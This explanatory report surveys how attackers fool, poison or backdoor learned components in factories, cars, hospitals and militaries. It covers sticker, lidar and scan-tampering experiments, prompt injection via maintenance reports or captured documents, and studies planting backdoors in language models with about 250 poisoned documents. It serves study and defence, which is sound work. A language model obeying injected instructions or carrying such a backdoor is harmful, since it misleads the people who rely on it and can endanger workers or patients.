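# Who is responsible for securing machine learning systems in safety-critical settings

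## What does it mean to secure a machine learning system on which safety depends?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Aircraft controls, radiotherapy machines and chemical plants have long belonged to this class. Traditionally, programmers wrote the software's behaviour line by line, and reviewers could compare each line with what its author intended. In machine learning, developers instead collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical model (its parameters, or weights) until the model's outputs fit the examples. A learned component is a part of a system that got its behaviour from such training. Securing a system that contains one means stopping people from deliberately making the system fail, and limiting the damage if they succeed.

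Suppose a robot arm packs crates in a factory. A camera above it films the floor, and a model turns each frame into a score. A score above zero means a person has come near, and the controller stops the arm. If the score is below zero, the arm keeps moving. The model is the only learned component; the controller, the brakes and the emergency button are ordinary engineering. Under EU law, the camera model is a safety component, which is a part intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that safety components of machinery can count as "high-risk" under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. High-risk systems face the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban.

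### Accidents, attackers and ordinary hackers

The camera model can miss a worker by accident, because steam has fogged the lens or because the training pictures contained nobody in orange overalls. Preventing such accidents is a matter of safety. The model can also miss a worker because someone has worked out how to make it do so, and preventing that is a matter of security. Machine learning researchers use the word "robustness" in both cases, for how well a system keeps performing when its inputs or surroundings change, and speak of "adversarial robustness" when an attacker makes the change. The AI Act has separate requirements for robustness and cybersecurity, which Nolte and colleagues read as covering unintentional and deliberate causes respectively. They also point out that the EU's older Cybersecurity Act counts both kinds of cause as cyberthreats, yet a certificate under that law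 can serve as evidence of compliance with the AI Act's narrower cybersecurity requirement.

A safety engineer can ask how often fog occurs and how often the model fails in it. These frequencies don't measure the risk of an attack, because an attacker can look for an input that makes the model fail and produce it on demand, however rare it is in normal operation. Security specialists therefore start from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker is assumed to know, want and be able to do.

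An adversarial attack manipulates the learned component's inputs, training data or parameters to make it fail or reveal information. Two other kinds of attack are easily confused with it. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write malware that shuts down the factory's network is using AI as a tool, not attacking the camera model. An intruder who logs into the controller with a stolen password and disables the stop function is carrying out an ordinary cyberattack on a system that contains AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction. It covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity. The factory needs protection from both adversarial and conventional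 attacks, but an adversarial attack may require no break-in. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier policy study from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives the example of putting a few pieces of tape on a stop sign.

### What an attacker can do, and when

NIST's taxonomy separates predictive AI, which classifies or estimates, from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. The goal may be to cause wrong outputs (an integrity violation), make the system answer late or not at all (an availability breakdown), or extract private information (a privacy compromise). With generative systems, the goal may also be misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on outputs.

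| Attack | When it strikes | What the attacker needs | In or around the robot cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | In service | Influence over the input, plus knowledge of the model or a way to query it or a similar one | A pattern on a jacket hides its wearer from the model |
| Poisoning | Training or retraining | Control over some training data, the training code or the parameters | Doctored pictures teach the model to ignore people who crouch |
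| Backdoor | Training, then in service | The means to plant a trigger, and later to show it | The model works until a certain sticker appears |
| Attack on confidentiality | Usually in service | Usually only the ability to send queries and read answers | An outsider reconstructs how the model works |
| Prompt injection | In service | Access as a user, or control over text that the model will read | A sentence in a maintenance report redirects a software assistant |

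In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a trained model's input so that the model gives a wrong output. An attacker with full knowledge of the model (the "white-box" case) can calculate the most damaging change directly. An attacker without that knowledge can query the model and observe its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and use that attack on the target. In a physical attack, the altered pattern must also work at different distances, at different angles and in different light. Researchers have achieved this with printed spectacle frames against face recognition and with black and white stickers on road signs, but these experiments do not show how often such attacks work on equipment in use.

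Poisoning attacks corrupt a model during training. Crude poisoning degrades the whole model, and the provider will usually notice the drop in accuracy. Targeted poisoning is harder to catch because it corrupts the output on a few chosen cases and barely changes the average. In some variants, the attacker doesn't need to control the labels and only submits subtly altered examples, which an honest labeller then labels. Retraining gives attackers repeated opportunities. Vassilev and colleagues describe industrial attack detectors whose owners retrain them on operating data to keep up with gradual drift in the plant. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can train the detector to accept a later, real attack. A robot supplier that updates its model every month with pictures from customers' factories would be exposed in the same way.

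Backdoors are a form of poisoning that should be listed separately. In the first demonstration, published in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the attacker's chosen class. Later work used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. An acceptance test for a safety-critical system will miss the backdoor if it never includes the trigger. Further training by the customer does not reliably remove the backdoor either, since researchers have built backdoors into pre-trained models that persisted through it.

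Some attacks on confidentiality harm privacy but not physical safety, such as those that reveal whether a given person's picture was in the training set or recover parts of the data. Model extraction, in which the attacker learns about the model's architecture and parameters through repeated queries, can threaten safety. It brings the attacker closer to the white-box case and makes evasion easier. An attacker with query access can also mount an energy-latency attack, which uses inputs that take the model unusually long to process. When a robot arm's stop function depends on the model, a half-second delay can be as bad as a wrong answer.

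Prompt injection affects large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models receive instructions and data as a single run of text, so an attacker can write data that works as an instruction. The attacker may be the user (direct injection) or a third party who plants the text in a web page, email or document that the model will later process (indirect injection). The camera model is immune because it reads no text. But suppose the factory adds an agent, a language model that can operate other software, and lets it read maintenance reports and adjust the arm's speed limit. Anyone who can get a sentence into a maintenance report might then be able to change the speed limit.

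### Why a small change can flip a decision

The simplest learned component that can be fooled is a linear classifier. Let the camera deliver a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, which makes 10,000 inputs x₁ to xₙ, each a brightness between 0 and 1. The model multiplies every input by a weight and adds the results to a constant b:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Now let an attacker change each input by at most e. To push the score down, the attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. Each pixel then lowers the score by e times the absolute size of its weight, and the whole picture lowers it by

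e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

No other change within the limit lowers the score more. If the weights have size 0.01 and e is 0.01, or about two and a half steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary digital image, the shift is 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.0. A frame showing a worker that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, so the arm keeps moving.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) set out this argument in general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The shift equals e times the average weight size times the number of inputs, so it grows with the number of pixels as long as the average weight does not shrink, while the change to any single pixel stays as small as before. They tried it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With e = 0.25, a large numerical change that still leaves the digits readable to people, the error rate rose to 99%.

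Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect. If each of the 10,000 pixels moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000, or 0.01. The frame still scores about 0.6. A safety engineer could therefore test the camera model with noisy pictures for years without finding the failure, even though an attacker can calculate it in a moment.

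Deep neural networks, which a real camera system would use, pass their inputs through many layers and have no single fixed weight for each pixel. Instead of weights, an attacker can use the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. The "fast gradient sign method" of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel by e in the harmful direction, as in the linear case. With e = 0.007, it changed the output of GoogLeNet, then a leading image classifier. They concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

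That explanation has not held up well, even though the method works. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents a way to compute a network's exact behaviour along the straight line between an image and its adversarial version. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that this line crossed many linear pieces, typically more than a line in a random direction, and that the slopes differed from the starting slope by over 250% on average. If the linear explanation were right, one piece would have covered the whole line, or at least the slope would have stayed roughly constant. Their networks were trained on two small standard image collections, so the result may not hold for every modern model, but it is evidence against assuming that the linear explanation applies unchanged.

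Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a deep network with enough units, unlike a linear model, can hold its output steady around each training example while giving different examples different outputs. Standard training does not encourage this. When they added adversarial examples to the training data, one network's error rate under their attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. On the examples that still fooled it, its average confidence was 81.4%.

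Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. One influential account holds that networks rely on patterns that predict well on clean data but do not survive small disturbances. Another starts from superposition, a network's tendency to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts then overlap, so changing one disturbs others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) showed in artificial settings that this overlap is enough to create the vulnerability, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) raises the possibility that it is the main cause. Although it leaves the cause an open question, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts: training on adversarial examples makes a network drop its fragile patterns, which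 leaves fewer concepts to overlap.

Stevinson and colleagues found that models trained on similar data develop similar patterns of overlap, which would explain why an attack on one model often works on another. This matters for safety because engineers commonly guard against failure by duplicating parts. If a second camera's model learned from similar pictures, the same attack may fool both models. The second camera is therefore a weaker backup against an attacker than against a broken lens.

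### Why nobody can patch it like a coding error

SQL injection, an ordinary software vulnerability, is a useful comparison. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and a carelessly written program passes them to the database as if its programmer had written them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately. Someone finds the faulty line, replaces it, tests the change and distributes an update, which fixes the vulnerability for every customer who installs it.

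The camera model's weakness lies in its 10,000 weights taken together. The code has no faulty line, and it calculates the altered frame's score of −0.4 as intended. Training produced these weights because they separate the training pictures well. To protect a frame that scores 0.6 against changes of 0.01, the absolute values of the weights would have to add up to less than 60, but they add up to 100. Halving every weight and the constant b doesn't help, because that halves the score too. The provider can retrain the model, but that also changes its behaviour on every other picture, and the new weights have a worst direction of their own. The Belfer Center notes that a training set is finite, while an attacker can invent endless variations.

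Prompt injection shows the same contrast in a language model. In December 2025, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning about it, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. The NCSC argues that common countermeasures try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. It recommends thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its privileges. The agency's David C., quoted in The Record, wrote that "prompt injection attacks will remain a residual risk", meaning one that remains after all protective measures have been taken. The NCSC advises managing that risk through careful design, building and operation.

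Some parts of the system can still be repaired. Conventional updates fix the server that runs the model. Once someone detects a backdoor, retraining or removing parts of the network can often restore the model. The factory can also fit a light curtain, a row of beams that cuts power to the arm when anyone breaks it, regardless of the camera model's output. This removes much of the weakness's effect, though the weakness remains. The AI Act's requirements apply to the whole system, as Nolte and colleagues observe, while most of the research deals with models alone.

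Vassilev and colleagues judge that three families of defences for the model itself have proved resilient against evasion. Adversarial training adds attacked examples, correctly labelled, to the training data. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most frequent answer, which gives a mathematical guarantee against sufficiently small changes. Formal verification tries to prove that the output stays correct for every input within a given range. The first two tend to reduce accuracy on normal inputs, while verification requires heavy computation and is difficult to apply to large networks. In the robot cell, lower accuracy is itself a safety problem, because a model that resists attacks better may miss more workers when nobody is attacking it.

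Their account of other defences is discouraging. One team bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another circumvented thirteen published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Theoretical work has shown that detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as building a classifier that resists them. Vassilev and colleagues call the design of models that are robust to poisoning by a supplier "a critical open problem". They also cite a theoretical method for creating undetectable backdoors, though its practicality is unproven. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms, so the main evidence for most defences is that they seem to work.

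According to the NIST report, formal verification gives strong assurance in fields such as avionics and cryptography, but it is very expensive, and developers use it mainly where regulations demand it. This bears on responsibility because better methods may exist for some time before anyone pays for them.

### Who could act

The guidance from Vassilev and colleagues is voluntary and does not recommend how much risk to tolerate. Someone else has to decide that, and a system like the robot cell involves six kinds of party.

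- The data supplier collects or labels the examples. This may be a specialist firm, the factories whose cameras send pictures back, or the unknown owners of thousands of websites.
- The provider develops the AI system, or a product containing one, and puts it on the market.
- The integrator builds the provider's component into a larger installation. Here that means mounting the camera, connecting the model to the controller and deciding whether anything else can stop the arm.
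- The operator runs the system in service. The AI Act's word is "deployer".
- The regulator sets minimum requirements, checks whether companies meet them and can penalise those that do not.
- The state buyer purchases systems for armed forces, hospitals or public transport, and can refuse products that fall short.

One organisation may fill several of these roles. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, divides the roles more broadly into three technical ones, which AI News lists as developers, system operators and data custodians. A financial firm that adapts an open-source model to detect fraud is both a developer and a system operator. For high-risk systems, the AI Act makes the provider responsible for meeting the robustness and cybersecurity requirements. The Belfer Center wanted governments, as regulators, to make security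 programmes compulsory for high-risk private uses and optional elsewhere and, as buyers, to make compliance a condition of sale.

Each of these parties controls only some of the means of prevention. Only the provider can retrain the camera model, but the jacket with the strange pattern appears on the operator's floor. The integrator decides about the light curtain, perhaps without learning how the model was tested. A backdoor makes this separation worse. The data supplier may have let it in, the provider may have missed it, and the operator, whose staff stand next to the arm, may have no way to look for it. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations often cannot audit a model's weights as they can audit open-source code.

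## How well do attacks work outside the laboratory?

An attacker in the laboratory usually knows the model's parameters and can feed it any image, while an attacker at the roadside usually has neither advantage. Since 2017, researchers have tested attacks on road signs, laser sensors, hospital scans and the training data of language models, with success rates from under 7% to nearly 100%. Much of the variation comes from how much the attacker knew and whether the researchers tested a single model or a whole vehicle.

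### Road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it a 45 mph speed limit sign. They had full access to the classifier's parameters. With a stationary camera at 15 combinations of distance and angle, 5 to 40 feet from the sign, their best sticker pattern succeeded every time. Another pattern, shaped like graffiti lettering, succeeded in two thirds of cases. They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, filmed it with a smartphone and classified every tenth frame. The best pattern produced the intended wrong label in 84.8% of these frames.

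Eykholt and colleagues ran these tests on two classifiers they had built themselves, not on any car's own recognition system. They cropped every image by hand to match the pictures they had used to calculate the stickers. When the cropping was partly random, one classifier gave the label the stickers were designed to produce in 70% of cases and the other in 60%, though at least 90% of the answers were still wrong.

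*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, carried out without access to the model. One success is weak evidence that attacks would work on other cars. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four recent car models, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. They also had no access to the cars' software, so they designed stickers using two publicly available substitute models and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars.

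Wang and colleagues tested 30 combinations of three published attack methods, two public models and five pairings of car and sign. They ran each combination three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. All four cars recognised the untouched signs in every run. The stickers never worked in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both against the stop-sign recognition of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

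An attack that works half the time will still fail three runs in a row one time in eight, so some of the 28 failures may be moderately effective attacks. The average can also understate the risk, because an attacker needs only one combination that works. On the vulnerable car, the two successful sticker designs were more reliable than in the original research, where one had transferred in fewer than half of cases and the other in fewer than a fifth. An attacker who can rent that car can test the stickers beforehand, and the same stickers may then work on every car with the same software.

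### Lasers against lidar

Many autonomous vehicles also carry lidar, a sensor that fires laser pulses and times their echoes to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. An attacker with a laser of the same wavelength can add false echoes or drown out real ones. Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, and others send them in a recognisable pattern, a technique called pulse fingerprinting. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with each other, but the features also hinder attackers. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* tested nine popular lidars, old and new. According to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds*, the newer ones resisted fake objects well, but the researchers could still hide real objects from them.

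Those experiments took place at short range. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues report in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* that nobody before them had attacked a lidar moving faster than 5 km/h. They put a self-aiming laser beside a private test road and tried to hide a pedestrian from an approaching car, with four runs at each of six speeds. The attack began when the car was about 110 metres from the laser. They knew the height of the lidar, and the road was straight and flat. They could attack the Livox Horizon, a newer lidar, without knowing how it scans, but they needed to know the scan timing of the Hesai AT128, which uses fingerprinting. The table gives their results at 60 km/h and how often the detection software found the pedestrian without an attack.

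| Distance between car and pedestrian | Livox Horizon: attack success | Livox Horizon: detection without attack | Hesai AT128: attack success | Hesai AT128: detection without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
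| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 32% |

At 60 km/h a car needs 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time, so a car with the first lidar would usually have detected the pedestrian too late. With the second lidar, the attack succeeded half the time at 20 to 30 metres, but the software also missed the pedestrian about half the time without an attack, so it's unclear how much the laser contributed. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in success at close range mainly to their own receiver, which missed some of the lidar's pulses, and they expect that better equipment would help. In a separate test with everything standing still, they hid a whole car from another fingerprinting lidar 12 metres away, with a 98% success rate over 15 seconds.

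They also attacked a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, a widely used open-source driving program. In the first test, they kept the vehicle to 5 km/h or less to avoid damaging the facilities. It stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable dummy car without the attack, but drove into the dummy under attack. In the second test, at up to 15 km/h, the most that the test road allowed, a fake wall made the vehicle stop and stay there for as long as the attack lasted. The tests therefore did not directly show that hiding a pedestrian would lead to a crash at 60 km/h.

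The detection software in the Autoware test grouped nearby points by a fixed rule and had no learned component, so the weakness lies in the sensor and retraining a model would not remove it. The lidar's maker could use a more complex fingerprint, but Sato and colleagues point out that this takes more laser power, which may harm people's eyes. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) also states that existing anti-interference features don't reliably prevent missed pedestrians.

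Some attacks need much less equipment. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirror-like surfaces, without any laser, to create phantom obstacles or conceal real ones, and triggered hazardous behaviour in Autoware. Other attacks target a vehicle's estimate of its own position, which many vehicles and robots calculate by comparing the current point cloud with a map. On the road, a car is typically less than a metre from the lane markings. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes the first real-world attack on the self-positioning of a lidar-equipped robot over a long drive. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended this type of attack to city streets and indoor spaces, where the many distinctive surfaces often make simpler methods fail.

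### What weakens an attack on the road, and what strengthens it

A wrong output matters only if the rest of the vehicle acts on it, and it may not if the car has stored an earlier, correct detection. Wang and colleagues showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four still registered the sign. Such a car stores a detected sign until it passes the sign's position, so a sticker has to hide the sign the whole time the car could detect it.

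If a sticker works at each of ten such moments with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it hides the sign for the whole approach with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The same memory helps an attacker who puts up a fake sign. If the car has only a 10% chance of detecting the fake at each moment, it registers the fake with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results to account for memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from roughly 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

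Wang and colleagues suggest that this memory may be a major reason for the low success rate in their road tests. Their results leave room for doubt, because the one car without this memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while the car that failed against two of them did store signs. Differences between the cars' models must matter as well.

Tracking, planning and braking software can also compensate for detection errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier research in which attacks that caused over 70% misdetection did not affect how the complete system drove. It also cites an attack in which patches on the road surface caused a car with automated lane centring to leave its lane before a driver could have reacted. Lane centring responds continuously to what the camera detects, which may leave later stages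 less time to correct a mistake.

Other sensors can stop an attack too. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, finds that hiding an object from a lidar leads to a collision only if the attack continues almost without a break while the object is close, and the lidar outweighs the other sensors when the vehicle combines their data. A camera or radar with enough weight could therefore prevent the crash. Nagata and colleagues detected false signals in attacks on positioning by comparing the vehicle's movement as measured by the lidar with its movement as measured by inertial sensors, which track acceleration and rotation and don't depend on light from outside. Autonomous vehicles commonly carry inertial sensors already, so this defence requires no new hardware.

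A sticker has to fool the camera at every distance from which it could read the sign, but Sato and colleagues' laser worked best at long range and less well close up. Higher speeds did not noticeably reduce the laser's success. Lighting has received less attention. Eykholt and colleagues did not control it, and Wang and colleagues tested only on sunny afternoons, so neither study shows how well stickers work at night or in rain.

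Newer vehicle designs may help attackers. In some, a single learned planner turns camera images directly into a path, which may remove intermediate steps where ordinary software could catch an error. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed patches against such planners on recorded drives. For one planner, the share of cases in which the planned path came dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. The patches never sent a planner off the road or into the wrong lane. The tests did not include any emergency braking that a real vehicle might add.

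### Medical scans

In a hospital, a doctor usually looks at the same image as the learned component and could notice tampering. *CT-GAN* (2019) tested whether radiologists would do so, using a program that adds realistic lung tumours to CT scans or removes real ones. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that 60 had been altered. They misjudged 99% of the scans with an added cancer and 94% of those with a removed one. A screening model that had won a million-dollar competition for lung cancer diagnosis was wrong about every altered scan.

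The attacker here needs access to the scans but no knowledge of the screening model. With a hospital's permission, the researchers hid a small device next to a CT scanner in 30 seconds. They could then intercept and change a scan of a medical dummy because the hospital's network carried the images unencrypted. They learned that hospitals commonly leave this internal traffic unencrypted, partly because older equipment doesn't support encryption.

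The screening model is not especially vulnerable in this case, because the altered scan does show a tumour and even a flawless model would report it. Encrypting and authenticating the images protects both the model and the radiologist, and the hospital and its equipment makers are responsible for doing this. The percentages are rough because they come from only three radiologists, but an effect this large is unlikely to be chance.

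The evidence for subtler changes to medical images is often weaker. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 studies of attacks that change one or very few pixels. The review presents medical diagnosis and driving as areas at risk, but it finds that researchers overuse toy benchmarks and test on too narrow a range of data.

### Poisoned training data

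An attacker can poison training data without going near the hospital or road where the model is used. Language models learn from text that developers collect from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text, for example 0.1%, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor didn't work with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every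 model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so poisoning 0.1% of the data would have taken about 155,000 of them. The attack worked with 250, or 0.00016% of the data. When Souly and colleagues gave finished models further training, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. The backdoor in that case made the model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused.

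The experiment starts with the attacker's documents already in the training data, so it doesn't measure how many would get past a provider's filters. The largest model tested was small compared with the leading commercial ones. In a related test with a different backdoor, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The attack also made the model produce gibberish on command, which is very different from convincingly recommending a fatal dose.

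Research on medical models comes closer to that. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (AHRQ PSNet, 2025) summarises a simulation in which Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. Even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients. NYU Langone, where members of the team work, gives the share as 0.001% of the training data. 250 documents may not be enough here, because a false claim about a common drug competes with many correct ones in the clean data, while a rare trigger phrase has no competition.

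Other researchers gave the attacker direct access to the model. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers planted false medical facts by changing just 1.1% of a model's weights, and checked the results on 1,025 examples. The model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* similarly found that fine-tuning on poisoned data barely changed scores on medical benchmarks. A hospital that chooses a model by its benchmark scores would therefore be unlikely to notice the manipulation. None of these experiments tested a manipulated model in patient care, so they don't show how often a doctor would catch the error.

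### Do real attackers bother?

Researchers carried out all of these attacks, and their studies document no confirmed malicious attacks on safety-critical learned components. This does not show that none have occurred, because the researchers tested what is possible and did not search for incidents.

Counting the entries in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, such as MITRE ATLAS, would overstate the number of malicious attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined cases that others had described as real-world attacks, most of them from MITRE ATLAS. In some, academics had attacked systems in commercial use without malicious intent, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants.

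According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues worked with industry for their paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* and could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft an attack in the real world. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) explains why attackers are unlikely to use gradients against software that detects intruders in network traffic. Outsiders can't inspect or query the model, and the features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. It is easier to make simple changes that require no knowledge of the model.

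The same argument applies to roads and hospitals. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can steal the sign, which would make human drivers miss it too. An intruder who has gained access to a hospital's scans could lock them and demand a ransom, which is a more certain way to profit than causing a false diagnosis. An attacker in peacetime also needs a reason to injure strangers by such an elaborate method, whereas an enemy in wartime benefits directly when a system fails.

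An attacker may still target a model without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever work best. The laser attack on the Livox Horizon also used no gradients, and the tampering with CT scans didn't depend on the screening model's gradients. The sceptics have a good case that defenders worry too much about gradient-based attacks, but a weaker case that attackers will leave learned components alone.

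The other reply to the sceptics is that victims may not recognise an attack. This is most convincing for backdoors, which Souly and colleagues note ordinary evaluations can miss. It is also plausible for lidar, because people can't see the infrared beam and, according to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds*, the false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones. In some of Sato and colleagues' runs without an attack, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time, so an investigator could easily mistake a failure caused by an attack for an ordinary error.

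Poor detection explains less about other attacks, because stickers and mirrors stay at the scene unless somebody removes them, and an extortionist has to tell the victim what happened. Operators could start looking for positioning attacks now. Nagata and colleagues' check uses sensors that autonomous vehicles commonly carry, so a company with a large fleet could run it on recorded drives and count how often the lidar and the inertial sensors disagree. Most disagreements would probably have innocent causes, but the company would know which drives to investigate.

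## What do armed forces stand to lose?

Armies have long hidden and faked equipment to deceive the people looking for it. They now use machine learning models for some of that searching, and use others to steer vehicles or guide weapons.

### Where deception would do damage

Drones, aircraft and satellites record far more than analysts can watch. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study by the American research organisation RAND, assumes a near future in which a model sifts this material and passes likely finds to an analyst. If the enemy hides a missile launcher from the model, the analyst never sees the picture. If the enemy sets out decoys, analysts waste time on false alarms, and after enough of these the commander may have to ignore the model. The Belfer Center counts this loss of trust as an attacker's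 goal in its own right. Such an attack needn't succeed often, because a commander who knows that the enemy can fool the model, but not when, has reason to doubt its correct reports too.

With weapons, there is less time to catch a model's mistake. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* cites Russian developers who say their Tyuvik attack drone can strike on its own once an operator has picked the target. Someone who fools the model in those last seconds saves the target or sends the drone into something else. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) quotes Matt Turek of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on a sticker that might make a model mistake a tank for a school bus. The opposite mistake would be worse, because it could lead to an attack on a school bus.

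Learned components also navigate vehicles. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* mentions resupply and casualty evacuation as jobs for driverless military vehicles. An attacker could stop such a vehicle by making it detect an obstacle that isn't there. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes work to let drones finish a mission after jamming has cut them off from their pilots. If an enemy jams the link and also fools the camera, such a drone has little else to guide it.

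The newest military use of machine learning is decision support. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed in May 2026 to put their most advanced AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. If a headquarters uses a language model to summarise captured documents, an enemy can write instructions to the model into documents it expects to be captured. If the model follows them, its summary might leave out a battalion.

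### RAND's tests

Zhang and colleagues asked whether an enemy could hide a valuable object from three kinds of sensor: cameras, imaging radar and radio interception.

Zhang and colleagues first measured how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a simple model on a standard collection of small photographs, and it classified 73% correctly. An attacker with full knowledge of the model cut this to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data, and worked from a substitute model, still cut it to 18%, so secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. They caution that the photographs may be so uniform that the substitute closely resembled the original. These attacks also changed every pixel, which in war would usually require breaking into the enemy's network first.

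For a more realistic test, they drove a Jeep through scrub and desert, filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet, and fixed printed patches to it or laid them along its route. They gave the attacker full knowledge of three detection models. When they added patches digitally to images from the models' training data, detection fell to nearly zero. The printed patches disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Against a distant surveillance aircraft, an enemy would plausibly need patches at least as large as a football field. The models were imperfect stand-ins for military ones, since none had a category for Jeeps and one often misclassified the Jeep as a building.

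Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at 30 frames a second, a patch that hides a moving vehicle in 99% of frames still lets the model spot it once every 3.3 seconds on average, which is enough to follow it. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. They probably aren't, because successive frames look almost the same and a patch that works in one is likely to work in the next, so the gaps between sightings could be much longer.

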